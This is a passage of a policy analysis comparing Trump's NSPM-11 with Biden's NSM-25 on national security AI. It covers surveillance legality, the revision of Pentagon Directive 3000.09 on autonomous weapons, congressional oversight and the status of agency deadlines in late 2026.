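Privacy advocates objected mainly to the removal of earlier safeguards. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The texts partly support this criticism. Both memorandums require agencies to obey the law, but Biden's added procedures to help detect violations. It called for privacy and civil liberties officials to be involved in decisions about AI, and for sufficient protection for whistleblowers. NSPM-11 contains neither requirement.

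Those procedures had weaknesses, and there is little public evidence of how well agencies followed them. Still, Trump could have secured the military's supply of AI without removing them. He could have amended NSM-25 to include the clause on disabling systems and kept the framework, at least until its replacement was ready.

A related criticism is that nobody has settled who decides what is lawful. Nguyen asked whether the authority belongs to the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to combine purchased location records into profiles of people who visited a certain mosque. If its lawyers conclude that the program is legal, the ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" does not block it. Those people would probably never learn about the program, so they could not challenge that conclusion in court.

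Biden's framework also left most legal judgments to the executive branch, but it set a few limits that applied even if an agency's lawyers thought a use was legal, and it classed several surveillance uses as high-impact. Under NSPM-11, more depends on the lawyers' initial judgment of whether a use is legal.

Horowitz saw trust as the central problem. He argued that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubted that the Trump White House did. He wanted Congress to keep watching how national security agencies use AI. Nguyen went further and proposed that Congress write the main parts of the memorandum into law, including the surveillance ban and the revised weapons rules, and pay for independent evaluation. A law would be harder for the next president to undo, but it would change little unless Congress defined unlawful surveillance more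 precisely than Trump did.

### Rewriting the autonomous weapons directive

The order with the most immediate military importance concerned Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, and Biden's Pentagon revised it in 2023. The central rule of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary by weapon. A ship's defensive gun may have to fire faster than a person can approve each shot, while a drone that hunts for vehicles over several hours gives people more time to intervene.

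The directive also sets testing requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts and takes countermeasures. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily.

The directive applies only to weapons. A language model that recommends targets to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary missile, is therefore largely outside it, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. Frontier models are most likely to affect combat through such recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more modest update of the existing definitions.

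Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to revise the directive and told him to review it every year afterward. CSIS noted that the directive had not been on a fixed review cycle before. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with technology, but it could also make them easier to loosen gradually.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, thought 90 days was too short. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) questioned whether the Pentagon had properly analyzed the risks to American troops. Hastily fielded weapons could kill US or allied soldiers, or civilians in a country that hosts American bases. That country might then restrict the bases or close its airspace, so an adversary would have a reason to trick the weapons into causing an incident. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also asked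 whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by June 26.

Congress already had some ways to monitor the directive. *Congressional Notification of Changes to Department of Defense Policy*, part of the fiscal 2024 defense law, gives the Pentagon 30 days to report any change to the directive. The fiscal 2026 law added a similar deadline for reporting waivers, including the reason for each waiver and its expected duration. These rules keep Congress informed but do not let it block the Pentagon's actions.

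Some legislators wanted more control. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine this would be a "big change". It would bring at least some of the language models that help staff officers under rules meant for weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate committee also approved provisions on the subject.

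### What agencies delivered

Trump set eleven deadlines in NSPM-11, compared with Biden's 30 in NSM-25. All of them fell within four months.

| Due in 2026 | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Revised Directive 3000.09 | Secretary of defense |
| September 3 | Policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and OMB |
| September 3 | Classified annex | Not specified |
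| September 3 | Plan for computing facilities and a test range | White House science adviser and OMB |
| October 3 | Faster purchasing from several vendors | Pentagon, ODNI and agencies with intelligence units |
| October 3 | Partnerships to protect companies' models | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA |
| October 3 | Joint exchanges of data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, ODNI and NSA |
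| October 3 | First steps toward a reserve of AI specialists | Office of Personnel Management |
| October 3 | AI curriculum for national security staff | ODNI and Pentagon |
| October 3 | Strategy for AI risk and security | ODNI, Pentagon and NSA |
| October 3 | Standard testing methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and ODNI |

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that the Pentagon had issued the revised directive or that it had missed the deadline. The latest public version still seemed to be the one from January 2023. If Hegseth signed a revision on September 3, he had to notify Congress by October 3, but he did not have to publish the notice. He could also have classified the revision, though that would depart from the Pentagon's practice with earlier versions.

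There was no clear public sign of the new policy for national security systems either. This was the most important of the eleven tasks for safeguards, because the policy was meant to fill the gap left by the framework. The Committee on National Security Systems, the interagency body that sets security rules for these systems, had to write it with OMB. Trump had only just re-established the committee in June (Edwards 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*), so it may have needed more than 90 days.

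Trump asked for the policy to match OMB's civilian rules, M-25-21, as far as appropriate. Biden had given almost the same instruction for his framework, covering M-24-10 and "any successor OMB policies". If the new policy follows M-25-21 closely, agencies will again have to test high-impact systems, assess their effects and keep humans in charge of them. But OMB's rules contain no list of prohibited uses, so matching them would not restore the nine prohibitions.

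The October tasks are harder to trace. Officials had to send the risk strategy and testing methods to the White House for review before publication, and the model exchanges may run entirely on classified networks. An agency could also have changed its purchasing process without announcing it. The lack of public documents is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored these orders.

The Pentagon meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. On September 30, four weeks after the directive was due, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs together. In a November 30 memo, the project's leaders set October 1, 2027 for the command's initial operations to begin (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They planned to discuss its proposed powers with Congress by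 the end of December and to send Trump a candidate for commander by January 7. They wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing authority if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation.
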